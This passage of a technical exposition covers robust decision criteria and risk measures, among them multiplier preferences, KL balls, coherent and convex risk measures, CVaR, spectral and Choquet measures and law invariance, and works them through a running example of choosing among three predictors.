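Variational preferences satisfy certainty independence if and only if they are plain worst cases over a set, which Andrews and colleagues call constraint preferences. Multiplier preferences with a finite λ violate the axiom. At λ = 1 the developer prefers B to A. Now suppose that each case goes to C with probability 0.9 and otherwise to whichever of A or B the developer chooses. The mixture's losses vary only a tenth as much, so the penalty matters ten times as much relative to them. The developer now prefers A, with a value of 4.74 against 4.78 for B. A would still be preferred if another predictor with a constant loss replaced C, as the weaker axiom requires.

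Savage's *sure-thing principle* singles out the KL penalty. Under this principle, if two acts have the same outcomes whenever some event fails to occur, those shared outcomes do not affect which act is better. Andrews and colleagues illustrate it with a researcher who tests whether an experiment followed its protocol. If the test finds no problem, the researcher chooses between two estimators, and otherwise uses a third procedure. The principle requires that the choice between the two estimators not depend on the third procedure.

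Maxmin can violate this. Suppose two predictors have the same loss x in condition 1. The steady one has a loss of 3 in conditions 2 and 3, and the uneven one has a loss of 0 in condition 2 and 6 in condition 3. Maxmin takes the worst case over frequencies of condition 3 from 0.05 to 0.3, with conditions 1 and 2 in the ratio 2 to 1.

| Shared loss in condition 1 | Steady predictor | Uneven predictor | Better |
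|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | Steady |
| x = 9 | 6.8 | 6.0 | Uneven |

The shared loss changes the ranking because it changes which distribution is worst. At x = 9, the worst case for the steady predictor makes condition 1 as common as the set allows. But under a KL penalty, condition 1 adds the same term, 0.6 exp(x/λ), to each predictor's average exponentiated loss, so the shared loss cannot change the ranking.

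Strzalecki's theorem says that variational preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle if and only if they are multiplier preferences, given a technical continuity axiom and at least three disjoint events that matter to the person. The case λ = ∞, ordinary expected utility, counts as one of them. The theorem works in two steps. Together with the other axioms, the sure-thing principle implies that the person ranks models by the reference average of φ(L) for some increasing function φ. The rule for added constants then implies that adding k to every loss cannot change this ranking, which is possible only if

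$$\varphi(x+k)=a(k)\,\varphi(x)+b(k)$$

for every x and k. The increasing solutions are linear functions and exponentials, and uncertainty aversion selects the exponentials that grow ever faster with the loss. By the formula above, these are the KL penalties.

The sure-thing principle does not mention divergence, so it is a substantive reason to prefer KL to other penalties. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, for example, discusses a penalty based on the χ² divergence. With this penalty, the criterion is the mean loss plus the variance of the loss divided by 2λ, provided λ is large enough. Changing a loss that two models share can change their variances by different amounts, so this criterion can violate the principle. But a developer who sees no need for the principle has no reason, on these grounds, to choose KL over χ².

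### A KL ball and a KL penalty

Hansen and Sargent also used a criterion that takes the worst case over a KL ball, meaning all Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. This is a special case of maxmin, but it is closely related to the penalty. For any Q in the ball and any λ > 0,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\le \mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\lambda\rho\le V_\lambda(L)+\lambda\rho$$

If the tilted distribution for some λ lies on the edge of the ball, both inequalities become equalities at that λ. The worst case over the ball is therefore the minimum of V<sub>λ</sub>(L) + λρ over λ, and the minimizing λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (Melo, 2026) uses this multiplier to link the two criteria for a person who gives up utility to acquire information and does not fully trust a prior.

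With ρ = 0.5, the worst-case losses are 5.15 for A, 4.18 for B and 5 for C, so the developer chooses B. The multiplier for B is about 1.7. The developer has in effect minimised V<sub>λ</sub>(L) + λρ over both the model and λ, so B also has the lowest V<sub>λ</sub> at λ = 1.7, and a colleague who uses a KL penalty with that λ makes the same choice.

If every loss becomes ten times as large, the first developer still chooses B, now with a multiplier of about 17. The colleague keeps λ at 1.7 and switches to C. With a ball, the multiplier is calculated and differs between models and between problems, whereas a person with multiplier preferences keeps the same λ throughout. Changing the stakes can therefore show which kind of preferences someone has, even though a single problem may not.

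The match also fails in the other direction. At λ = 1 the developer with a penalty chooses B, whose worst-case distribution has a KL divergence of 1.37 from the reference. If the developer switched to a ball with that radius, B would have the same worst-case distribution but a value of 5.30, because no penalty is subtracted, and C would be better at 5. Strzalecki reports that applied economists use the penalty rather than the ball because it is easier to analyse. That is a good reason to solve one problem in place of the other, but the two preferences still differ.

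### Ambiguity among models and fear that all are wrong

A multiplier preference has one reference distribution. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues allow for a person who has several models in mind and suspects that none of them is right. They distinguish *structured* models, which have a scientific or practical motivation, from *unstructured* models, which are other distributions that the person considers only as a guard against error. If 𝒫 is the set of structured models, the criterion in terms of losses is

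$$\sup_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\lambda\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\Big\}=\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{L/\lambda}\big]$$

The penalty now depends on the distance to the nearest structured model. On the right-hand side, the person applies the multiplier criterion to each structured model and takes the highest value. The set 𝒫 represents ambiguity about which model is correct, and λ represents the fear that all of them are wrong. When λ is infinite, this fear disappears and the criterion becomes maxmin over 𝒫.

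The predictors show the two concerns separately. Suppose the developer posits either a single model, in which condition 3 has frequency t = 0.1, or the set of all models with t from 0.05 to 0.3.

| Structured models | No fear that all are wrong (λ = ∞) | Some fear (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Only t = 0.1 | A 2.10, B 2.70, C 5.00: choose A | A 7.85, B 4.85, C 5.00: choose B |
| Every t from 0.05 to 0.3 | A 3.63, B 3.43, C 5.00: choose B | A 8.40, B 5.40, C 5.00: choose C |

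Either concern alone moves the developer's choice from A to B, and both together move it to C. Someone who sees the developer choose B cannot tell which concern caused the choice.

The axioms use two preferences. The first is a cautious judgement that ranks one act above another only if it has the better multiplier value under every structured model, so it leaves some pairs unranked. The second determines actual choices. It must agree with the judgement wherever the judgement ranks the pair, and otherwise it must favour a constant act over an uncertain one. With λ = 0.5, B has a value of 4.51 at t = 0.05 and 5.40 at t = 0.3, while C always has a value of 5. Neither predictor is better under every model, so the developer chooses C.

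This default is a strong assumption because it makes the person treat disagreement between models as a reason to take the safe option, even if most of the models favour the other option. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that the person still has some trust in the structured models. If every structured model makes event E at least as likely as event F, the person will bet on E rather than F for the same prize.

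### Trusting part of a model

A KL penalty treats all departures from the reference alike, as long as they have the same divergence. Often a researcher trusts some parts of a model more than others. Andrews and colleagues give the example of an experiment run by two teams, in which the researcher is confident that the first team followed the protocol but not that the second did. A plain ambiguity set could hold the first team's data to the model and leave the second team's unrestricted, but it would then take the possibility that the second team invented its data as seriously as the possibility that it did everything correctly. Their *constrained multiplier* criterion combines a set 𝒬 with a penalty inside it:

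$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\big\}$$

In the weather example, suppose that long records convince the developer that condition 3 never makes up more than 30% of cases, but the developer is unsure about everything else. At λ = 0.3 the plain penalty selected C. With this limit added as a constraint, the values are 3.84 for A, 3.64 for B and 5 for C, so B is best. Without the constraint, the worst case for B put nearly all the weight on condition 3, which the developer now rules out.

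Andrews and colleagues derive the criterion from a constraint preference and a multiplier preference. The combined preference ranks a loss profile above a constant loss exactly when a person can split each into two parts, such that the constraint preference favours the profile's first part over the constant's first part and the multiplier preference favours the profile's second part over the constant's second part. This axiom is less intuitive than the sure-thing principle, since people don't naturally split losses this way. Its main use is to show that the combination follows from the two simpler preferences.

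If 𝒬 consists of the distributions under which certain averages φ equal zero, the logarithmic formula survives with one extra term:

$$\inf_{\beta}\ \lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[\exp\big(L/\lambda-\beta^{\top}\varphi\big)\big]$$

The vector β holds one multiplier for each average, and the minimisation over β is convex.

A researcher who fears misspecification may still choose the same estimator. Andrews and colleagues prove that under squared error and with no constraints, the ordinary maximum likelihood estimator remains the best choice in large samples, whatever the value of λ. The penalty replaces the squared error with its exponential, which is also symmetric and grows with the size of the error, and maximum likelihood is optimal in large samples for any such loss. The three predictors' losses are not symmetric, because the high losses all fall in one rare condition, and the choice of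 predictor depends on λ.

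## Which risk measures are worst cases over sets of distributions?

Worst cases over distributions also appear in mathematical finance. A regulator who sets a bank's capital requirement needs a *risk measure*, a rule that turns an uncertain loss into one number. Several familiar risk measures are worst cases over sets of distributions, though their usual definitions use only one distribution.

### Coherent and convex risk measures

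The risk ρ(L) of a position with uncertain loss L is the smallest amount of capital that would make the position acceptable. In a learning problem, L can be a predictor's loss profile, and the developer chooses the predictor with the lowest ρ(L). Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four axioms. With losses as positive numbers, they are:

1. *Monotonicity.* If L is at most L′ in every state, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(L′).
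2. *Translation invariance.* For any constant a, ρ(L + a) = ρ(L) + a.
3. *Positive homogeneity.* For any k ≥ 0, ρ(kL) = kρ(L).
4. *Subadditivity.* ρ(L + L′) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(L′).

A measure that satisfies all four is *coherent*. Translation invariance follows from what capital is for, since a sure extra loss of $1 million requires exactly $1 million more capital. Subadditivity means that two positions held together never need more capital than the sum of what they need separately. This is reasonable because one may do well when the other does badly.

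Value at risk, a standard measure in banking, is not coherent because it can penalise hedging, which an ambiguity-averse person would like. At tail fraction α it is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. Suppose one predictor has a loss of 10 only in condition 2, which covers 30% of cases, and another has a loss of 10 only in condition 3, which covers 10%. At α = 0.35 both have a value at risk of 0. If a coin toss decides which predictor handles each case, the expected loss is 5 in both conditions and 0 elsewhere. It is now positive in 40% of cases, so the value at risk rises to 5.

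Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, objected to positive homogeneity. A position ten times as large can be more than ten times as risky, for example because a large holding is harder to sell. They kept monotonicity and translation invariance but replaced the other two axioms with convexity:

$$\rho\big(\delta L+(1-\delta)L'\big)\le\delta\rho(L)+(1-\delta)\rho(L'),\qquad 0\le\delta\le1$$

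A measure that satisfies these three axioms is a *convex risk measure*. Every coherent measure is convex, since subadditivity and positive homogeneity together imply convexity.

### From the axioms to a worst case

On a finite set of states, ρ is a convex risk measure if and only if there is a penalty function c such that

$$\rho(L)=\sup_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-c(Q)\big\}$$

It is coherent if and only if there is a set 𝒬 of distributions such that

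$$\rho(L)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]$$

Föllmer and Schied credit the coherent version to Artzner and colleagues and, in a different context, to the statistician Peter Huber.

One direction is easy. For each Q, the expression in braces is monotone and convex in L and rises by a when every loss rises by a, and the supremum keeps these properties. For the other direction, Föllmer and Schied use the set 𝒜 of acceptable losses, those with ρ(L) ≤ 0. They define the penalty of Q as the highest expected loss under Q of any acceptable position:

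$$c(Q)=\sup_{K\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbb{E}_Q[K]$$

1. Translation invariance makes L − ρ(L) acceptable. So 𝔼<sub>Q</sub>[L] − ρ(L) ≤ c(Q) for every Q, which means that ρ(L) is at least as large as the supremum.
2. Suppose ρ(L) were strictly larger. Then some number m would lie between the supremum and ρ(L), and L − m would not be acceptable.
3. The set 𝒜 is convex because ρ is convex, and closed because a finite convex function on a finite-dimensional space is continuous. A hyperplane therefore separates L − m from 𝒜. That is, there are weights w, one for each state, such that the weighted sum of L − m is greater than the supremum of the weighted sums over 𝒜.
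4. No weight can be negative. By monotonicity, a position stays acceptable if its loss in one state falls, however far, and with a negative weight on that state the weighted sums over 𝒜 would have no upper limit. The weights are not all zero, so they can be rescaled to sum to one, which makes them a probability distribution Q.
5. Under this Q, 𝔼<sub>Q</sub>[L] − m > c(Q), so 𝔼<sub>Q</sub>[L] − c(Q) > m. But m is above the supremum, which is a contradiction.

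If ρ is also positively homogeneous, any positive multiple of an acceptable position is acceptable. The supremum that defines c(Q) is then either 0 or infinite, and 𝒬 consists of the distributions with penalty 0. On an infinite space, convexity no longer guarantees that 𝒜 is closed, so Föllmer and Schied have to assume that it is.

The definition of acceptability determines the penalty c. If a position is acceptable when the average of e<sup>L</sup> under the reference distribution is at most 1, then c is the KL divergence and ρ is the multiplier criterion with λ = 1.

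### The match with preferences

These axioms are close to the ones that decision theorists impose on preferences. If utility is the negative of loss, they correspond as follows.

| Risk measure | Preferences |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Monotonicity |
| Translation invariance | The weaker certainty independence of variational preferences |
| Translation invariance and positive homogeneity | Certainty independence |
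| Convexity | Uncertainty aversion |

A coherent measure is therefore maxmin expected utility, and a convex measure is a variational preference, both with a linear utility function. The number ρ(L) is the constant loss that the person considers exactly as bad as L (for a convex measure, after adding a constant to make ρ(0) = 0).

Linearity excludes some preferences that satisfy all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. A developer who has no ambiguity and minimises the average squared loss at the training frequencies has such preferences. Predictor A's average squared loss is 9.9, so A is as bad as a constant loss of √9.9, or 3.15. If A's loss rises by 1 in every condition, the equivalent constant rises only to 3.89, not 4.15, so translation invariance fails. No convex risk measure of the original losses can therefore represent the developer's preferences; it would have to be a measure of the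 squared losses.

The philosopher and statistician Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability (1991) contains the same object under another name. Walley starts with the gambles that a person is willing to accept. The *upper prevision* of an uncertain loss L is the smallest constant a that makes L − a acceptable. It is coherent if it never exceeds the highest possible loss and is positively homogeneous and subadditive. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, credit Pelessoni and Vicig (2003) with the proof that, for bounded losses, coherent upper previsions and coherent risk measures coincide. The main step is short. If L ≤ L′ in every state, then

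$$\rho(L)\le\rho(L')+\rho(L-L')\le\rho(L')+\sup(L-L')\le\rho(L')$$

so monotonicity follows from the other properties, and a similar argument gives translation invariance. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015) lists coherent risk measures, along with belief functions and possibility measures, among the special cases of Walley's coherence.

Walley's theory does not need a reference distribution. Each distribution in the set can be thought of as a committee member with precise beliefs, and a gamble is acceptable only if every member votes for it. Finance and imprecise probability reached the same axioms for different reasons, which Fröhlich and Williamson take as evidence for the axioms. However, both theories assume from the start that losses lie on a linear scale, and much of the agreement follows from that assumption.

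### CVaR and its set

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at tail fraction α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. If a condition lies partly inside that fraction, only the part inside counts. For predictor A at α = 0.2, the worst 20% of cases are all of condition 3 (10% of cases, loss 9) and a third of condition 2 (another 10%, loss 2), so the CVaR is 5.5.

| Tail fraction α | A | B | C | Choice |
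|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training average) | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.0 | A |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 5.0 | A |
| 0.2 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | B |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | C |

The choice changes from A to B when α falls below 0.4 and from B to C when it falls below 0.15.

Whether a condition can be split affects the average. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, calls the tail average *expected shortfall* and uses "conditional value at risk" for the average loss given that the loss is at least as high as the cutoff. For A at α = 0.2, the cutoff is 2 and 40% of cases have a loss of 2 or more, so this second average is 3.75. The second average is not always coherent. The two definitions agree when the loss has a continuous distribution.

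CVaR uses only the reference distribution P, but it is the worst case over the set

$$\mathcal{Q}_\alpha=\big\{Q:\ Q(z)\le P(z)/\alpha\ \text{for every state } z\big\}$$

The highest expected loss in this set comes from giving the state with the highest loss as much probability as the limit allows, then the next highest, until the probabilities sum to one. Each state that reaches its limit has 1/α times its reference probability, so the result is the average loss over the worst fraction α. At α = 0.2 the limits are 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and only the limit on condition 3 has any effect. The worst distribution for both A and B is (0, 0.5, 0.5), which gives expected losses of 5.5 and 4.5. At α = 0.1 no limit has any effect, so the set contains every distribution over the three conditions and CVaR is the highest loss in any condition, as in robust optimisation.

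Developers can train on CVaR without searching over distributions, because it also equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_{\tau}\Big\{\tau+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(L-\tau,0)\big]\Big\}$$

For any threshold τ and any Q in the set, the expected loss under Q is at most τ plus the expected excess over τ under Q. The limit on Q keeps that expected excess to at most 1/α times its value under the reference distribution. The resulting bound equals the worst-case expected loss when τ is the cutoff for the worst fraction α. For B at α = 0.2, the cutoff is 3 and the bound is 3 + (0.1 × 3)/0.2 = 4.5. A developer can minimize the bound over τ and the model's parameters together, and examples with losses below τ do not affect the gradient for the model's parameters.

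The formula also avoids the bias that comes from averaging CVaR over small batches. Suppose a developer calculates CVaR at α = 0.2 separately on random batches of two cases and averages the results. The worst 20% of each batch comes from the case with the higher loss, so A's average over many batches is 2.97 instead of 5.5. For a fixed τ, the expression in braces is an ordinary average, so small batches estimate it without bias.

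### Weighting losses by rank

CVaR ignores everything outside the tail. At α = 0.2, B's loss in condition 1 could rise from 2 to 3 without changing its score. Acerbi considers an investor who cares about such differences, and proposes a larger family that includes CVaR. Sort the n losses in a sample from highest to lowest, L<sub>(1)</sub> ≥ … ≥ L<sub>(n)</sub>, and give each rank a weight:

$$M_\varphi(L)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi_i\,L_{(i)}$$

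Acerbi proves that a weighted sum of losses, ranked from worst to best, is a coherent risk measure if and only if the weights are non-negative, sum to one and never increase from one rank to the next. Such measures, called *spectral risk measures*, each assign "bigger weights to worse cases", as he puts it. The general version replaces the weights with a function φ(p), where p is the fraction of cases that are worse.

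Decreasing weights are enough for coherence because any such φ is a mixture of the flat weights that define CVaR at different tail fractions, and a mixture of coherent measures is coherent. For example, half the training average plus half the CVaR at α = 0.2 gives 3.8 for A, 3.6 for B and 5 for C. The worst-case distribution for A and B is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), which gives condition 1 positive weight again.

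The weights cannot increase, because subadditivity can then fail. If a developer drops the worst tenth of cases as probable labelling errors and averages the rest, the predictor that fails only in condition 3 scores 0 and the one that fails only in condition 2 scores 2.22. Their summed profile, (0, 10, 10), scores 3.33, which is more than the sum of their separate scores, 2.22. This trimmed average is therefore not a worst case over any set of distributions, though it is a sensible way to handle bad labels.

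### Capacities and the Choquet integral

Insurers use rank weights to set premiums. Charging only the expected claim would yield no profit on average, so they calculate the expectation as though large claims were more likely than the model implies. This calculation replaces probability with a *capacity*, a function v that assigns a number to every event. The empty event has value 0, the certain event has value 1, and an event's value is never smaller than that of any event it contains. Unlike probabilities, the values of two disjoint events need not add up to the value of their union.

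The *Choquet integral* extends expectation to capacities. For non-negative losses it is

$$\int_0^\infty v(L>x)\,dx$$

A *distortion risk measure* is a Choquet integral with v(E) = g(P(E)), where g is an increasing function from 0 to 1. CVaR at α = 0.2 has g(p) = min(p/0.2, 1). B's loss is above x with probability 1 for x below 2, with probability 0.4 for x between 2 and 3, and with probability 0.1 for x between 3 and 6. The integral is therefore

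$$2\,g(1)+1\,g(0.4)+3\,g(0.1)=2+1+1.5=4.5$$

With g(p) = p, the same calculation gives 2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.7, the training average. Every spectral measure is a distortion measure whose g(p) is the total weight that φ assigns to the worst fraction p of cases. Since φ never increases, g is concave.

When g is concave, the integral gives a worst case because it adds the conditions from the highest loss to the lowest, and concavity gives the most weight per unit of probability to the condition added first. Each condition's weight is the increase in g when it is added. Any other order would also give a probability distribution. In the example, the six possible orders produce four different distributions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), which are the corners of the set 𝒬<sub>0.2</sub>. B's expected losses under them are 2, 3, 4 and 4.5, and the highest, 4.5, comes from adding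 the conditions in order of B's losses, from highest to lowest.

More generally, a capacity is *submodular* if

$$v(E\cup F)+v(E\cap F)\le v(E)+v(F)$$

for all events E and F. A distorted probability is submodular when g is concave. The Choquet integral is then the highest expected loss over the *core*, which contains every distribution that gives no event more probability than v does. If g is convex instead, the same argument gives the lowest expected loss over a set, the criterion of an optimist.

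### A distortion that is not a worst case

Psychologists and economists often describe people's choices with an inverse-S-shaped distortion, which is concave near 0 and convex near 1. Cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, uses distortions of this shape. People who choose this way overweight both the rare best outcomes and the rare worst ones. Someone who buys both insurance and lottery tickets might be choosing this way.

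A simple example is piecewise linear, rising from 0 at p = 0 to 0.3 at p = 0.1, 0.7 at p = 0.9, and 1 at p = 1. It gives 30% of the weight to the worst tenth of cases and 30% to the best tenth. Suppose two predictors have losses (10, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10).

| Loss profile | Probability of the highest loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 10) | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| (0, 10, 10) | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Even mixture, (5, 5, 10) | 0.1 | 6.5 |

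The person with the inverse-S distortion rates the mixture worse than either predictor because it loses the chance of a perfect score, which they value highly. A worst case over a set of distributions cannot rank the mixture below both predictors. Under any distribution, the mixture's expected loss is the average of the two predictors' expected losses, so its worst case is at most the average of theirs, here 5.25. This person is averse to some gambles and attracted to others, and no ambiguity set reproduces their choices in every problem.

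### When hedging has no value

Two loss profiles are *comonotonic* if neither ever rises between two states while the other falls. A and B are comonotonic, since both are lowest in condition 1 and highest in condition 3. Comonotonic profiles cannot hedge each other, and the Choquet integral of their sum equals the sum of their integrals, a property called *comonotonic additivity*. At α = 0.2, the combined profile of A and B, (3, 5, 15), has a CVaR of 10, which is the sum of their separate CVaRs (5.5 + 4.5). *Bounds on Choquet Risk Measures in Finite Product Spaces with Ambiguous Marginals*, by Ghossoub, Saunders and Zhang, cites David Schmeidler's classical result that monotone risk measures with this property are Choquet integrals.

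Schmeidler's axioms for preferences of this form require independence only for mixtures of comonotonic acts. This requirement is weaker than full independence but stronger than certainty independence, because a constant act is comonotonic with every act. So Choquet preferences with a submodular capacity are maxmin preferences, but some maxmin preferences are not Choquet preferences.

The developer who takes the worst case over frequencies of condition 3 from 0.05 to 0.3 has preferences of the second kind. The comonotonic profiles (0, 6, 0) and (0, 6, 6) have worst-case losses of 1.9 and 3.2, which total 5.1, but the worst-case loss of their sum, (0, 12, 6), is only 4.6. The first profile is worst when condition 3 is rare and the second when it is common, so no single distribution is worst for both. A Choquet integral calculated from the highest probability that this set gives each event would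 value the sum at 5.1. It is higher because it is the worst case over every distribution that satisfies those bounds, including some outside the developer's set.

### Kusuoka's theorem

CVaR, and every other distortion measure, is law-invariant, which means that it depends only on the distribution of the loss under P. A law-invariant measure therefore cannot treat two equally likely states differently because the developer understands one of them better. The mathematician Shigeo Kusuoka proved in 2001 that every law-invariant coherent risk measure is a worst case over mixtures of CVaRs:

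$$\rho(L)=\sup_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}\int \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)\,d\mu(\alpha)$$

ℳ is a set of probability distributions μ over tail fractions. If the measure is also comonotonic additive, ℳ needs only one μ and the measure is spectral, as Ghossoub and colleagues note.

The theorem requires a *nonatomic* probability space, in which any event of positive probability can be split into events of smaller positive probability. The weather table does not meet this requirement. Its events have probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, all different, so two profiles with the same distribution are the same profile and every risk measure is trivially law-invariant. The worst case over frequencies from 0.05 to 0.3 is therefore law-invariant, but it is not a worst case over mixtures of CVaRs. Under any such mixture, the value of a fixed loss, divided by the probability of the event on which it occurs,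 never rises as the event grows. But under the worst case over frequencies, this ratio for a loss of 6 is 1.9/0.3, or about 6.3, on condition 2 alone, and 3.2/0.4, or 8, on conditions 2 and 3 together.

### Sensitivity to rare events

Fröhlich and Williamson classify law-invariant coherent measures by their *fundamental function*, which gives the measure's value for a loss of 1 on an event of reference probability p and 0 elsewhere. For a distortion measure, this is g(p). Many coherent measures can share a fundamental function. The spectral measure is the most pessimistic of them because it takes the worst case over every distribution that satisfies the bounds on event probabilities. Fröhlich and Williamson also characterise the most optimistic one. They conclude that the most important differences among risk measures come from how the measures treat tail events.

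Suppose a predictor has a loss of 1 in one case in 10,000 and no loss otherwise. The average loss is 0.0001, and the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.0005, five times the average. This factor never exceeds 1/α, however rare the failure. With g(p) = √p, the value is 0.01, a hundred times the average, and the factor grows without limit as the failure becomes rarer. The highest possible loss is 1 regardless of how rare the failure is.

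The distinction matters most when losses have no upper limit. Suppose the chance of a loss above x is x<sup>−1.5</sup> for x above 1. The average loss is 3 and every CVaR is finite, but the measure with g(p) = √p is infinite. Two models with such tails would both score infinity, so a developer could not use this measure to compare them. In a finite sample, the score would depend almost entirely on a few extreme examples.

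Fröhlich and Williamson also replaced the average loss with coherent and spectral measures in practical learning problems. They used CVaR-based graphs and Lorenz curves to compare the resulting losses. Economists use Lorenz curves to show income inequality, and here the curves show how unequally the loss is spread across cases. They report solutions that were more robust and more risk-averse than those from average loss. An objective that gives high losses more weight should produce roughly this result, so the experiments show that the method works in practice but give little reason to prefer one spectrum over another. Others have used coherent measures for similar purposes, and Fröhlich and Williamson cite five papers on risk-averse reinforcement learning from 2015 to 2021.

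The choice of weights remains open. Acerbi found no purely financial argument for one spectrum and treated φ as an expression of the investor's attitude to risk. Combining several risk measures into one doesn't avoid the choice, since Fröhlich and Williamson show there are about as many legitimate ways to combine them as there are risk measures.

A spectral measure also depends on its reference distribution, which may be uncertain. Ghossoub and colleagues study a bank whose loss depends on market prices and on whether a trading partner defaults. The bank has only ambiguous beliefs about each factor, which the model represents with capacities, and does not know how the two factors are related. They calculate the highest and lowest values a Choquet risk measure can take across the joint capacities consistent with those beliefs. The bank's distortion and its uncertainty about how the factors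 are related enter the calculation separately.

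## Does a worst-case objective express ambiguity aversion or only risk aversion?

When a developer trains against many distributions that all lie in a divergence ball around one reference distribution, the developer's choices are the same as those of someone who is certain of the reference frequencies and dislikes variable losses, even though the developer seems to be responding to ambiguity. An ambiguity set expresses ambiguity aversion only if it treats some frequencies as better known than others.

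### Why one reference distribution gives a law-invariant objective

The KL and χ² divergences are f-divergences. For any distribution Q, let r be the factor by which Q changes the reference probability of each state. The ball contains every Q with 𝔼<sub>P</sub>[f(r)] ≤ ρ, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. For KL, f(r) = r log r.

1. Take any Q in the ball. In each state, replace r with its reference average over all the states that have the same loss.
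2. The expected loss 𝔼<sub>P</sub>[rL] stays the same, because weight moves only between states with equal losses.
3. Since f is convex, the averaging cannot raise 𝔼<sub>P</sub>[f(r)], so the new distribution is still in the ball.
4. The search for the worst case therefore needs only those distributions whose factor r depends on the loss alone. Their divergences and expected losses depend only on how often each loss occurs under P.

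The objective is therefore law-invariant, and the same argument covers penalties proportional to an f-divergence.

In the weather example, suppose the developer splits condition 1 into 1a and 1b, each with frequency 0.3, the same as condition 2. Years of traffic records support the frequency of 1a, but the developer guessed the frequency of condition 2. One predictor has a loss of 6 in condition 1a, another has a loss of 6 in condition 2, and both have zero loss elsewhere. A KL penalty with λ = 1 gives both a value of 4.80. If the developer instead fixes the frequency of 1a at 0.3, lets the frequency of condition 2 range from 0.15 to 0.45, and takes the worst expected loss, the first predictor gets 1.8 and the second gets 2.7.

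### The learner and Ellsberg's urns

Suppose a robust learner chooses between Ellsberg's known and unknown urns. A state specifies the colour drawn from each urn, and the reference distribution gives each of the four states probability 1/4. A $100 bet on red from either urn then wins with probability 1/2 under the reference distribution. The two bets have the same payoff distribution, so the learner is indifferent between them for any divergence and radius.

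With a KL ball of radius 0.082, the worst distribution lowers the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.3, so the learner values each bet at $30, including the bet on the urn with known contents. A very risk-averse person who trusted the even odds completely could also value both bets at $30.

Earlier, multiplier preferences did reproduce Ellsberg's pattern, with values of $50 for the known urn and $38 for the unknown one. That calculation used the same formula, but the theorist had already decided to trust the known urn's odds by modeling it as a lottery outside the states, where the worst case could not change them.

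### Probabilistic sophistication

In 1992 the economists Mark Machina and David Schmeidler defined a person as *probabilistically sophisticated* if the person ranks acts only by the distribution of outcomes each act has under a single probability distribution over the states. Their definition also requires the person to prefer a distribution that makes good outcomes more likely, a requirement that *Aggregate then evaluate* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2025) relaxes slightly.

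Expected utility is one example, but the person need not weight outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. One criterion adds a tenth of the average payoff to nine-tenths of the average over the worst tenth of cases. By this criterion, a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing is worth $949,000, less than a sure $1 million. Yet a 10% chance of $5 million is worth $50,000, and an 11% chance of $1 million is worth only $11,000. Many people likewise choose the sure $1 million and the 10% chance of $5 million in a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Expected utility rules out this pair of choices, because the two questions differ only in 89% of cases, where both options pay $1 million in the first question and nothing in the second. The criterion is a worst case over a set of distributions, but it depends only on the payoffs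 and their known odds.

A probabilistically sophisticated person is indifferent between bets with the same probability of winning, and Ellsberg's majority violates this condition. Epstein and Zhang (2000), in *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, use probabilistic sophistication to separate risk from ambiguity. They define ambiguity by a person's behaviour and give axioms under which the person is probabilistically sophisticated about the unambiguous acts. A law-invariant learner is probabilistically sophisticated about every act, so by this standard its choices show only an attitude to risk. Royset (2024), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, describes many risk measures as also accounting for ambiguity about the probability model. A developer may use a law-invariant measure for that reason, but the resulting choices do not reveal it.

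Maxmin expected utility can express ambiguity aversion. In *Probabilistic Sophistication and Multiple Priors*, Marinacci (2002) showed that, under conditions he considered mild, a maxmin decision-maker is probabilistically sophisticated only if they maximise ordinary expected utility. The main condition is that all the priors agree on the probability of some event that is neither impossible nor certain. The reasoning also assumes that events can be split as finely as needed.

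1. Suppose every prior gives event E the probability e. The person then knows the odds of a bet on E and of a bet against it.
2. Let F be any event with the same reference probability as E. A probabilistically sophisticated person must value bets on and against F the same way, so every prior also gives F the probability e.
3. Take two small disjoint events with equal reference probability, and add the same third event to each, so that both unions have the reference probability of E. Every prior gives the unions equal probability, so it also gives the two small events equal probability.
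4. This holds for all such pairs, so every prior equals the reference distribution, and the set contains only one distribution.

Divergence balls avoid this conclusion because the distributions in a ball assign different probabilities to every event that is neither impossible nor certain, including a fair coin landing heads if the coin is part of the state. A developer who wants to hold one well-measured frequency fixed has to give up law invariance. In the urn example, restricting the ball of radius 0.082 to distributions that give red from the known urn a probability of one half raises the value of a bet on red from that urn to $50. A bet on the unknown urn is still worth $30, so the learner now prefers the known urn, as Ellsberg's majority does.

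### A KL penalty and exponential utility

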